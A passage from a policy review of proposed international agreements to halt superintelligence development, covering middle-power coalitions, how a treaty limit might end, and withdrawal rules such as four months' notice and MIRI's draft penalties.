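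Other plans avoid choosing a side. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers should neither seek self-sufficiency nor cut valuable partnerships. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends partnerships built on complementary strengths. Both plans are much easier for governments to accept than an embargo and would give members a better bargaining position, but neither would by itself stop anyone from building superintelligence.

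### Leaving an agreement and ending it

A halt also needs a way to end, or governments that expect great benefits from AI will hesitate to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a single member may withdraw.

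A fixed end date for a limit on AI is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the time preparing to race. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the limit until there is an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. A council of experts could decide when that had happened, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter or how much risk to accept. Finke recommends combining the two approaches, with a limit that holds for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it.

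Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, a member could leave before the outsider had finished building. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in one sample require longer notice. Four months would also cover the two-month restart that Gan considers, but a country that plans to cheat has no reason to give notice.

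MIRI's draft makes leaving much harder. A country that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and it can still face sanctions, sabotage or attack if it then races for superintelligence. The rule, if it could be enforced, would remove most of the advantage of leaving. But the United States and China would have to accept it before either had seen whether the other kept its word. Finke argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom to change its mind.
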